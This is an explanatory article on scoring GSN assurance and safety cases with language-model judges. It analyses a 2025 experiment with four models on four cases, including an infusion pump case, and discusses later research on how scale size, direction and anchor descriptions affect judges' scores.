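# Scoring assurance cases with a language model: consistency, prompts and validation against experts

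## Assurance cases, their review, and what a model's score is meant to say

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety, security or reliability. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Engineers in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries write these cases to persuade a regulator or certification body that a product is fit for use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), leading AI developers have more recently included safety cases in their safety policies.

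Before anyone accepts an assurance case, someone has to read it closely and decide whether the argument holds up. One possible shortcut is to ask a language model to rate the case from 1 to 5, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tried with four models in *LLMs as Judges*. What such a rating could mean depends on what an assurance case contains and what a human reviewer looks for in it.

### One goal in the safety case of an infusion pump

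An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In patient-controlled analgesia, the fluid is a painkiller, often an opioid, and the patient presses a button to get a dose. Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (2012) cited 87 recalls of infusion pumps and 56,000 adverse event reports between 2005 and 2009, with serious injuries in 34% of the reports and deaths in 1%. In the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named safety assurance cases as one way to make the pumps safer and recommended that manufacturers include one when they submit a new or modified pump for review.

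Researchers working with the FDA have also developed a reference design, the Generic Patient-Controlled Analgesia pump (GPCA). The University of Minnesota group wants its GPCA documents to serve as a common reference for people who develop and review assurance cases. Yu and colleagues reprint part of a GPCA safety case, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for these arguments.

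The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) sets out the rules of GSN in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A GSN diagram looks like a tree. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a set of lower goals adds up to the goal above them. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence such as a test report. Authors can also attach context, assumptions (statements they take as true without support) and justifications (their reasons for arguing this way). Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, because a claim would then support itself.

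Put into words and shortened, one part of the pump case looks like this:

- Overinfusion is mitigated. *(undeveloped)*
- Underinfusion is mitigated.
  - This holds when someone has programmed too low a flow rate.
    - Safety requirement SR6.1.4 is the right one for that cause.
  - It also holds when the real flow differs from the programmed rate.
    - Safety requirement SR1.2 is the right one for that cause.
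      - The 15-minute period in SR1.2 is appropriate.
      - So is the use of a flow rate sensor.

The underinfusion branch shows roughly what the overinfusion goal lacks. An author could fill the gap by naming how a pump might deliver too much (a rate programmed too high, or a flow faster than the programmed one), giving the safety requirement that guards against each, and arguing that each requirement is adequate. The argument would also need evidence that this particular pump meets the requirements. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, suggested infusion pump test results, hazard analysis reports or clinical validation data. How much evidence is enough depends on the danger. The FDA's guidance, as Chapman (2015) quoted it in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, calls for an argument in proportion to the pump's risk and complexity and to how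 familiar its hazards are.

None of this appears under the overinfusion goal. In GSN, a hollow diamond beneath a goal marks it as undeveloped, which means the author has deliberately stopped there. A reader of this document therefore has no reason yet to believe the claim, although it may be true and someone may already have checked it. Undeveloped goals are ordinary in a draft or in an excerpt printed in a research paper, but this one would be a serious gap in a case submitted for approval, since nobody can call a painkiller pump safe without dealing with overdose. A reviewer needs to know which kind of document they are reading, and a prompt that asks a model for a score needs to include the same information.

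### Who reviews a case, and why it takes so long

The organisation that built the system normally reviews its own assurance case first, and then the certification authority decides whether to accept it. SCSC recommends involving the authority early, even though it can rarely approve an unfinished case. At that stage, the best a developer can expect is a "non-negative" response, meaning that the authority has found no serious flaw in the reasoning or evidence so far. For the internal review, SCSC wants people who have kept some independence from the writing of the case, or who can at least take the regulator's point of view.

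Reviews are slow partly because safety cases can be large. The GPCA excerpt has 27 elements, but a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to a survey that Yu and colleagues cite. Reviewers also often have trouble finding the argument. They have to dig through the documents for the claims and the evidence, which SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", and their first rounds of comments end up being about presentation and hardly touch the reasoning. The author has also usually known the system for much longer than the reviewer has, and skips steps that seem obvious or uses acronyms that an outsider can't follow.

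Mistakes at this stage can have serious consequences. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) cites a major aviation accident involving the failure of a minimum safe altitude warning system, which an earlier analysis traced to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case. Reviewers therefore need help, but the same risk is a good reason to be careful about who or what provides it.

### The four review criteria

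SCSC describes a review as four steps, each of which depends on the one before and is harder. Yu's team used these four steps as the criteria on which a model rates a case.

The reviewer starts with **argument comprehension**, which means identifying the main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This should take little effort if the author has used GSN properly, but it does expose diagrams that have the right shapes but contain no real argument.

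To check **well-formedness**, the reviewer looks for structural faults such as circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role, and disconnected fragments. At this step the reviewer finds the undeveloped overinfusion goal and a labelling error. The overinfusion and underinfusion goals in the GPCA excerpt are both called G3, although GSN requires every label to be unique. SCSC notes that software might perform some of these checks automatically, and finding duplicate labels should not require a language model.

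An argument has **expressive sufficiency** if the author has written down enough for a reader to understand it fully. In the pump case, a reviewer might want to know whether "mitigated" means that the pump prevents any excess dose or that it sounds an alarm within some number of minutes. If the answer is missing, the reviewer can ask for more context before continuing.

**Argument criticism and defeat** is the hardest step, because the reviewer has to decide whether the premises are strong enough to carry the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to consider:

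- Coverage: does the evidence deal with every known hazard, or only with some of them?
- Dependency: are two strands of evidence really independent, or do both start from the same flawed model?
- Definition: is the claim too narrow or too loose? SCSC's example is a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".
- Directness: does the evidence concern the product itself, or only the process that produced it?
- Relevance: do the tests apply to this version of the software, or to an earlier one?
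- Robustness: does the system meet its requirement with room to spare, or only just?

At this step the reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in an assurance case. In an example from Gohar and Lutz, the claim is that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. In its guidance on reviews, SCSC distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion, as when the case states that a failure has never occurred and an old incident report shows that it has. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premise, even if the premise is true. For example, someone might conclude that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. If the car is on a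 private road, that conclusion doesn't follow, even if the speed is right.

Looking for defeaters guards against confirmation bias, the habit of collecting only what supports a claim. Gohar and Lutz cite the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of what that habit can lead to. The search is slow and depends heavily on the analyst's experience and imagination. Assurance arguments are also generally inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable without proving it, so in theory a reviewer can always think of another circumstance that would undercut an inference. SCSC advises using judgment about when to stop, so two competent reviewers could easily reach different verdicts.

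The four criteria overlap. For example, an empty overinfusion goal is an unsupported claim under well-formedness and a gap in coverage under argument criticism, and DeepSeek-R1 reported it under argument comprehension. SCSC also warns that an argument can look weak at the fourth step only because it is badly expressed, which is a third-step fault, and advises reviewers to consider stopping when a step goes wrong. Averaging four separate ratings may therefore count a single fault two or three times.

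SCSC adds the task of auditing the evidence. The reviewer confirms that the test reports and hazard logs exist, opens them, and checks that they support the claims that rely on them. A model that receives only the text of the case can't do this.

### The model as judge

A judge here is a language model asked to rate a text. Yu and colleagues wrote prompts that each contain an explanation of GSN, the assurance case, one review criterion with a short description, and a scale. The case is written as structured prose, an indented text version of the diagram much like the pump fragment above. The scale runs from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). For any score other than 1, the model must also give reasons or suggest improvements.

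Yu's team used three types of prompt. A zero-shot prompt states the task without a worked example. A chain-of-thought prompt sets out steps to reason through, such as listing the problems, explaining each one and suggesting a repair. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, which here was another assurance case with a review written by a person. The team ran the chain-of-thought steps both with and without this example.

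The model returns a score and a written review, and the review is easier to check. If the review includes a claim that the overinfusion goal has no evidence beneath it, anyone can check the diagram. A score of 3 doesn't identify a specific flaw to look for, and it might reflect one serious gap or a dozen minor ones.

The score is also a rating of the argument, and only indirectly of the pump. A well-built pump can have a badly written safety case, and false test reports can make the case for a dangerous pump persuasive. It is therefore most sensible to read a score as a prediction of the approximate rating an expert would give the same document using the same criterion.

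### Consistency, calibration and validity

Consistency is how closely scores of the same case match when the run, the judge or the model version changes. A judge that scores every case 3 is perfectly consistent but useless, because it gives the pump case with the empty overinfusion goal the same score as a version in which someone has filled the gap.

Calibration is how closely a given score matches the score experts would give. The judge that always answers 3 can appear well calibrated, because if the experts' ratings of a mixed batch of cases average 3, the two averages agree exactly. A judge that rates every case one point worse than the experts do is poorly calibrated by comparison, but it is far more useful, since subtracting one point corrects it. Both comparisons require expert ratings. Yu's team found no public set of reference reviews, which they attributed to proprietary and security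 concerns. Even where ratings exist, experts disagree with one another, so the target is somewhat imprecise.

Validity is whether the score measures the quality of the argument at all. If someone gives the two goals labelled G3 different labels and changes nothing else, a better score for well-formedness would be fair. If the score for argument criticism and defeat also improves, the judge has rewarded tidiness, because the overinfusion goal is as empty as before.

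## The direct experiment: four models score four assurance cases

Before Yu and colleagues published their experiment in November 2025, other researchers had used language models to write assurance cases and to suggest defeaters, but Yu's team found no earlier work in which a model reviewed a case. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about using models for assurance work. According to Yu's team, the pair concluded that nobody could answer definitively without more research.

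### The cases, the prompts and the runs

The models scored four assurance cases, all of which people had written by hand and published in research papers:

- a safety case for a lane management system in cars (76 elements)
- a safety case for the part of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, that predicts the paths of other road users (38 elements)
- the GPCA pump case with the empty overinfusion goal (27 elements)
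- a security case for the server software of an instant messaging system (24 elements)

A fifth case, about a highly automated car, served as the worked example in the one-shot prompts. Yu's team picked it at random.

The team knew in advance that two of the four cases had faults. In both the pump case and the messaging case, several elements share a label. The messaging case also has goals with nothing beneath them, because space was limited in the original publication.

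Each prompt covered one case and one of the four review criteria, so there were 16 prompts of each type: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, and one-shot with chain-of-thought. The team gave every prompt to each of four models five times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all on their default settings. This produced 320 reviews for each type of prompt and 960 in total.

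The chain-of-thought prompts differ by criterion. For well-formedness, the model must list every label, group the labels by type and mark any repeats before looking for structural faults. The zero-shot prompt has only two sentences on this criterion and doesn't mention repeated labels, so a difference in results may not come from the step-by-step reasoning.

### The scores

A lower score is better, since 1 means totally correct. These are the average scores over all four cases, four criteria and five runs:

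| Model | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | One-shot with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.61 | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.09 | 3.39 | 2.96 |

The average scores are all near the middle of the scale, ranging from 2.5 to 3.75 even when split by criterion. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the models agreed the cases were moderately correct and needed more work. But the published averages combine all four cases, so a model with an average near 3 could have given almost every case a 3, or it could have given the lane management case a 2 and the pump case a 4.

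DeepSeek-R1 was the most severe model with every type of prompt. With the zero-shot prompts, its average score was almost a point worse than GPT-4.1's, on a scale only four points long. The chain-of-thought prompts narrowed the gap between the most and least severe models to about a third of a point, mainly because the three models other than DeepSeek-R1 became more severe.

GPT-4.1's average score changed the most, going from 2.61 to 3.25 when the team added chain-of-thought steps to the prompt, although the cases were the same. If a company sent back every case that scored worse than 3, the choice of prompt could determine whether an average case was sent back. The order of the models also changed with the prompt. GPT-4.1 was the most lenient with the zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought, and Gemini when the prompt also included a worked example.

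The models gave middling scores to cases that human experts had written. At least for well-formedness, this is unsurprising, though Yu's team seem a little surprised by it. Two of the four cases break the rule on unique labels and have unsupported goals, so a score of 1 would have been a mistake.

### How often the models gave the same score

The team used Fleiss' kappa to test whether the models agreed on individual scores. It measures how much more often several raters give identical scores than chance would predict. A kappa of 1 means the raters always match, 0 means they match only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they match less often than chance predicts. For example, if four raters ignore the case and each gives a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, any two of them will still match on about half the cases, and their kappa will be about 0.

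Yu and colleagues calculated one kappa for each combination of criterion and prompt:

| Criterion | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | One-shot with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | −0.093 | 0.034 | −0.043 |
| Well-formedness | 0.056 | −0.021 | −0.075 |
| Expressive sufficiency | −0.162 | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | −0.154 | −0.001 | 0.145 |

Nine of the twelve values are negative, and the highest is only 0.145. Knowing that one model gave a case a 3 was almost no help in predicting whether another would do the same. This was true even for well-formedness, where one might have expected the models to agree because much of the work is checking labels and looking for missing support.

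Yu's team conclude that the models have quite different interpretations of what makes a good assurance case. That may be right, but these numbers can't establish it, because Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. If DeepSeek-R1 ranked the cases exactly as GPT-4.1 did but always scored them one point more harshly, kappa would count every pair of scores as a disagreement.

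Severity probably explains part of the result. With the zero-shot prompts, the models' averages are furthest apart and agreement is worst, with a mean kappa of −0.09. With chain-of-thought prompts, the averages are much closer together, but the mean kappa rises only to 0.00, and it stays there when the prompt includes an example. So something other than overall severity probably contributes to the disagreement too.

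### Two oddities in the numbers

Some of the scores can't have been whole numbers. For each model, prompt and criterion, the average covers 20 scores (four cases, five runs each). The average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, but two of the published averages are 3.075 and another two are 3.375. For an average of 3.075, the 20 scores must add up to 61.5.

Most likely, a model sometimes answered with a score like 3.5, or with a range that the team recorded as its midpoint. The prompts specify a linear scale from 1 to 5 and don't rule out fractions. All four odd averages come from chain-of-thought prompts on argument criticism and defeat, the hardest criterion. There may be more half points elsewhere, since two in the same group would add up to a whole number and wouldn't be visible in the average.

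This also slightly affects the kappas. Fleiss' kappa treats scores as categories, so a 3.5 that isn't rounded first counts as its own category and matches neither a 3 nor a 4.

Yu's team also don't state what they counted as one rated item when they calculated kappa. One of their kappas is −0.0009, which rules out the obvious choice of one score per model per case (for example, the average of the model's five runs, rounded to a whole number). With four models and four cases, any kappa calculated that way would be either exactly 0 or at least 0.0013 above or below it.

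The team may have treated every run of every case as a separate item, which gives 20 items, or calculated several kappas and averaged them. Treating runs as items would be a bit strange, because it would pair GPT-4o's third run on the pump case with DeepSeek-R1's third run when only the run number links them. The 20 items would also cover only four different cases, so the kappas would look more precise than they are. Yu's team have put a replication package online, which is the first place to look for the individual scores before building on these kappas.

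### What the expert thought of the written reviews

The only human ratings in the experiment are of the reviews that the models wrote. Yu and colleagues rated each review on three qualities, which they took from an earlier study of model-written defeaters:

- Informativeness: does the review explain concretely what is wrong, where and why?
- Coherence: how free is it of hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical statements that the model presents as fact?
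- Usefulness: would it help the developer of the case, or a person reviewing it?

Each quality has a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is again the best score. Two of the paper's co-authors, both with at least five years of experience in software engineering and a background in system assurance, separately rated a random sample of the reviews. They met several times to agree on guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews.

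Averaged over the models and criteria, that expert's ratings were:

| Quality (1 is best) | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | One-shot with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3.19 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Usefulness | 3.92 | 3.01 | 3.12 |
| Coherence | 2.56 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

The chain-of-thought prompts made the reviews far more informative, which isn't very surprising because they require a description and a repair for every fault and the zero-shot prompt doesn't. Usefulness improved by almost a point but only reached the middle of the scale. Coherence hardly changed, and for GPT-4.1 it didn't improve at all. So the reviews became much more specific but not much more reliable, which could mislead a busy reader who takes detail as a sign of care.

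Adding the worked example made little further difference. Yu's team call one-shot with chain-of-thought the best type of prompt, but their averages over the three qualities improved by less than 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, stayed the same for GPT-4.1 and got worse for GPT-4o. The differences between models were larger. With the one-shot prompts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, averaging 1.95 overall, followed by GPT-4.1 at 2.19, GPT-4o at 2.49 and Gemini at 2.53.

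### Mistakes in the reviews

One of Gemini's mistakes shows how a small fault in a case can lead a model to a wrong answer. The pump case labels two goals G3, one for overinfusion and one for underinfusion. Gemini reported that both lack supporting evidence and suggested adding some. This is correct for overinfusion, but the underinfusion goal has a whole branch beneath it. Yu's team think the shared label caused the mistake. A careful human reader would see that the goals are different and object to the shared label.

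GPT-4.1 found all five repeated labels in the pump case, G3 to G7, in one of its well-formedness reviews. No model did this every time, although all four regularly found at least half of them.

Missed gaps are more worrying than missed labels. All four models overlooked some undeveloped goals, and sometimes they found none of them. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the empty overinfusion goal in the reprinted review, but a developer who runs a model once can't count on it to catch such a gap.

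The reviews were least useful on expressive sufficiency. The models didn't have the documents that the cases refer to, and they criticised the references as vague or incomplete, which doesn't help a developer who has the documents. If these criticisms also made the scores worse, the models were marking the cases down for documents that the team had left out of the prompt.

With the zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 could all spot elements that break GSN's naming rules, such as a context whose label doesn't start with C. With chain-of-thought prompts, they sometimes stopped reporting these errors, perhaps because the detailed steps kept them from checking for other faults. All three also sometimes didn't follow the required format for reporting faults.

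The models did better at generating doubts about evidence. In the Baidu Apollo case, one set of operational testing logs supports two goals, one about the system's design and one about its operation. DeepSeek-R1 generated the objection that the logs might not cover both, which is a reasonable point for a reviewer to raise. Yu's team call this a rebuttal, but it better fits the SCSC's description of an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that the logs support the goals, not evidence that either goal is false.

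None of the prompts include a rule for turning a list of faults into a score, which may explain why the reviews improved so much while agreement on the score stayed at chance level. Two models could find the same empty goal and describe it well, but one could give the case a 2 and the other a 4.

### What the experiment didn't measure

The experiment's biggest gap is that no expert scored the four cases, so it provides no evidence about calibration. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews and gave the lowest scores, but without expert scores for comparison, we can't tell whether its severity was justified or whether it is a good reviewer that marks everything too severely.

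The team could have run a weaker test without experts. They knew that the pump case and the messaging case had repeated labels and unsupported goals, so a sensible judge should usually give those two worse scores for well-formedness than a case without such faults. The averages over all four cases don't show whether this happened.

The averages also hide how much each model varied between runs. A model that scored a case 3 five times has the same average as one that gave it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Someone who plans to rely on a single run needs to know which of these is closer to what the models did. Yu and colleagues collected the data to answer that but published only the averages.

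The ratings of the reviews mostly reflect one person's opinion. The team don't report how closely the two experts agreed on the sample they both rated, and agreement may have been low. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts who rated model-written defeaters in a 2024 study agreed only a little. The expert in the 2025 experiment was also a co-author, and the special notation in many of the chain-of-thought reviews would have made it easy to tell which prompts they came from. Bias alone probably can't explain a drop from 3.19 to 1.53, but it could explain the small differences in coherence.

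Finally, four cases are very few, and even the largest has only 76 elements. Because the cases were public, some may also have been in the models' training data. Yu's team included the fairly recent Baidu Apollo case partly to reduce this risk, but they accept that the risk remains.

### Newer models

The four models are now old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the other three in the first half of 2025. For comparison, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of how models reason about human rights cases, used three models released in April 2026 as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

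As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes like Gemini's error about G3. It's harder to guess whether they would agree on the scores, because each model would still have to set its own standard for what separates a 2 from a 4.

The closest newer work compares a language model's ratings with a human expert's on a narrower task. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) generated cybersecurity assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. They used two small language models, BERT and LLaMA, to decide whether one statement supports another, and highlighted the words that influenced each decision. The expert, who was responsible for the product, rated how well these highlights explained the decisions on a scale from 1 to 5 (best),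 and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also rated them.

The expert preferred BERT's explanations. They averaged 2.89 and 3.06 in two versions of the test, while LLaMA's averaged 2.17 and 1.94. The judge gave all four sets almost the same rating, between 3.17 and 3.38.

Ikhwantri and colleagues also asked whether the small models' decisions were correct. When the models saw all the intermediate steps of the argument, the expert accepted 50% of BERT's decisions and 17% of LLaMA's. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted 11% of BERT's and 39% of LLaMA's, so it ranked the two models in the opposite order. The study was small, with 60 examples and one expert, who was also a co-author, and Qwen2.5-32B is an older model. Unlike the experiment on whole cases, though, it compared the judge's ratings with a human expert's ratings of the same material.

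## Defining the scale: what each number stands for

Yu's prompts described scores of 1 and 5 but not 2, 3 or 4. Anyone who wants more usable scores has to decide what the judge rates, how many points the scale has, which end is best and how to describe each point. Most of the research on these choices dates from 2026 and covers chatbot answers, summaries and single sentences, so it is only a rough guide for assurance cases.

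### What the judge rates

A judge can rate a whole case, one review criterion or one claim. A single score for the whole pump case would have to combine the repeated labels, the empty overinfusion goal and the quality of the evidence, and a reader couldn't tell which of them had lowered it. Yu's separate scores for each criterion partly avoid this problem and may also be slightly more accurate. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' English writing, models tended to agree slightly better with human assessors when assessing each criterion separately.

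Scoring each claim separately is even more precise, because a developer who sees a bad score for "Overinfusion is mitigated" knows where to look. But every claim can score well even if the claims together don't support the top goal. Applying one criterion to the whole case is probably the best compromise for a numbered scale.

### How many points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six public test sets, 25 from each. The team compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. These are the results for all the items and for three of the six test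 sets:

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but it was only slightly better than 0 to 100 and wasn't the best on every test set. Agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. It was around 0.9 for sentence similarity and below 0.6 for summaries and chatbot answers, which are more like assurance cases because the rater has to weigh several qualities at once.

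The students and models could also use fractions on all three scales, so the 0 to 5 scale didn't limit them to six scores. The study is therefore evidence about which range of numbers to put in the prompt, but it doesn't show how many levels a rater can tell apart.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, got a somewhat different result with ten newer models. They had the models rate how positive or toxic more than 1,000 sentences were, and compared the ratings with averages from human raters. Expressed on a 1-to-7 scale, the models' average error per sentence was 0.44 points when they scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and 0.55 when they scored from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3.

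The −3-to-3 scale probably accounts for part of that gap. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, likely because 0 looks like "neutral" when it is the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. With the −3-to-3 scale excluded, the typical difference was 0.07 points.

More unusual scales cause bigger problems. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 range. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. With two more test sets included, the share that differed by more than 10 points averaged 19.9% on tasks that call for judgment, such as rating a piece of writing, and 11.8%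 on tasks with a checkable answer.

The cause seems to be that the model tends to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 more than half the time, which converts to only 80 out of 100. A safety case is unlikely to be rated on that scale, but scores also differed between ordinary scales. Converted to a score out of 100, the average for one set of chatbot answers was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on the 0-to-10 scale.

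Five levels may already be too many for some criteria. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes an attempt to define five levels for each criterion. The differences were sometimes too fine even for experts, so the developers used yes/no ratings for those criteria. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's five-level score exactly matched the experts' combined score for 66.7% of 135 items and was within one level for 98.5%, so nearly all of its misses were by one level.

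A five-point scale of whole numbers is a reasonable starting place for scoring an assurance case. If the person writing the scale can't explain how a 3 differs from a 4, it's better to merge the two.

### Which end is best

On Yu's scale, 1 is the best score. In principle the direction shouldn't matter, because a judge that follows the descriptions would give a 1 where it would otherwise give a 5. Largely the same team that tested the 13 scales checked this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They had seven judges score five sets of material three times: on the normal scale, on a reversed scale and on the normal scale again. To compare the directions on a five-point scale, they subtracted each reversed score from 6.

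The repeat shows how much the scores vary when the scale stays the same. When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries twice on the normal scale, 90.1% of its scores were identical. When the team reversed the scale, only 65.2% matched. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversing the scale lowered agreement more than repeating the ratings did in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of material, though some differences were tiny.

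For six of the seven judges, direction mattered least when they rated a summary's consistency with its source, which they could check against the text, and more when they rated coherence and relevance. If assurance cases follow the same pattern, direction would affect scores for argument criticism and defeat more than scores for well-formedness.

These results show that making 1 the best score can change the scores a model gives, but not that it makes them less accurate. Yu's team used one direction throughout, so nobody knows how much the direction affected their scores. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the GPT-4o model they tested, was one of the judges most sensitive to direction.

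One remedy is to score each item in both directions and average the results. This brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a small amount, but it doubles the number of runs. Another option, which takes fewer runs, is to choose one direction, state it clearly in the prompt and reverse the scale for a small sample of cases to see whether the scores change. Making 5 the best score is safer, since most research on judges uses scales where higher is better.

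### What each point means

In Yu's prompts, a score of 1 means the case is perfect and a 5 means it is totally flawed "and therefore inadequate to support the certification of the system", but many real cases fit neither description.

Two judges could follow the instructions and still rank two versions of the pump case in opposite orders. In the first version, every branch is complete except overinfusion, which has nothing beneath it. In the second, the argument is complete but contains ten typing errors. Neither version is perfect or totally flawed. The first is inadequate for certification, so it matches half of the description of a 5. A judge that counts faults would rate the second version worse, because it has ten faults and the first has one, while a judge that considers how serious the faults are would rate the first worse.

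Descriptions of the individual points, usually called anchors, can settle this. Here is one possible scale for well-formedness, on which 5 is the best score:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The structure has no faults. Every label is unique, and every claim leads down to evidence. |
| 4 | There are only typing or labelling errors, however many, and it is still clear what supports what. |
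| 3 | At least one fault makes it unclear what supports what, such as a piece of evidence with no obvious role. No claim that the top goal depends on is circular or lacks support. |
| 2 | At least one claim that the top goal depends on has no support or rests on a circular argument, but most of the main branches are sound. |
| 1 | Most of the main branches have missing or circular support. |

The judge gives the lowest score whose description fits. The version with the empty overinfusion goal gets a 2, and the version with ten typing errors gets a 4. A version with both problems also gets a 2, because the worst fault determines the score, however many faults there are. If one of the typing errors gave two goals the same label, and a reader could no longer tell which evidence belonged to which goal, the version with only typing errors would drop to a 3.

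Someone else might define the scores differently, for instance by giving a 1 to any case that fails to address a hazard that could kill a patient. That's legitimate as long as the judge and the experts use the same descriptions. The scale is meant for finished cases, so a draft with deliberately undeveloped goals would need different wording.

Some evidence suggests that language-model judges need clear criteria, but there is less evidence that they need a description of every score. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4o's scores for chatbot answers with human scores. The correlation was 0.666 when the prompt included criteria and 0.591 when it didn't. Describing only the scores of 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five.

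This gives Yu's design only limited support. The descriptions in that test came from detailed, hand-written criteria, and the prompt also included a model answer worth a 5. "Perfect" and "totally flawed" give a judge much less guidance. The test also used older models and scored short answers, not 500-page documents that may be good except for one fatal gap.

Describing the top score seems to help. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, the team told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For maths answers on the awkward 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For chatbot answers it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognise than "correct".

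The middle descriptions are worth writing even if they don't improve agreement, because they help readers interpret the scores. The Salamandra developers described every point because they wanted to know what each score meant.

### When averaging is doubtful

The steps on the well-formedness scale above clearly differ in size, although Yu's prompts call the scale linear, which implies equal steps. The difference between a 5 and a 4 can be a spelling mistake, while the difference between a 3 and a 2 is a main claim without proper support. The numbers therefore rank the descriptions but don't measure the distance between them.

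An average depends on the distances between the points on the scale. Suppose case A scores 5 on one criterion and 2 on another, and case B scores 3 on both, with 5 as the best score. Case A averages 3.5 and case B averages 3, so case A ranks higher. But if a safety engineer considers a 2 almost as bad as a 1, and values the five points at 0, 10, 70, 90 and 100, case A averages 55 and case B averages 70, which reverses the ranking even though the scores are the same.

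The lowest score and the median of an odd number of scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the order of the points. For a safety case, it's usually best to show the score for each criterion, since a good average can hide a fatal gap.

Averaging is easier to defend when the scores come from repeated runs on the same case and criterion. If five runs give 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.6 fairly represents a case that falls between two descriptions. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five GPT-4o scores correlated better with human scores (0.666) than the median (0.648) or the most common score (0.647) did. But if two runs give a 1 and a 5, someone should read both reviews to find out why they differ.

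### One overall score or many yes/no items

The alternative to a numbered scale is a list of yes/no questions and a fixed rule for combining the answers. "Does every goal have something beneath it?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How well formed is this case?", and each "no" identifies a particular fault.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the result. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models on 413 legal research questions. For each question, attorneys listed about nine items that a correct answer had to include. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available credit on average, but only 42.9% of its answers met every requirement and also passed a check on their cited sources. The team preferred the stricter figure because one missing authority can make a legal answer unusable. A fatal gap can do the same to a safety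 case, but a rule that awards partial credit could still give that case a high score.

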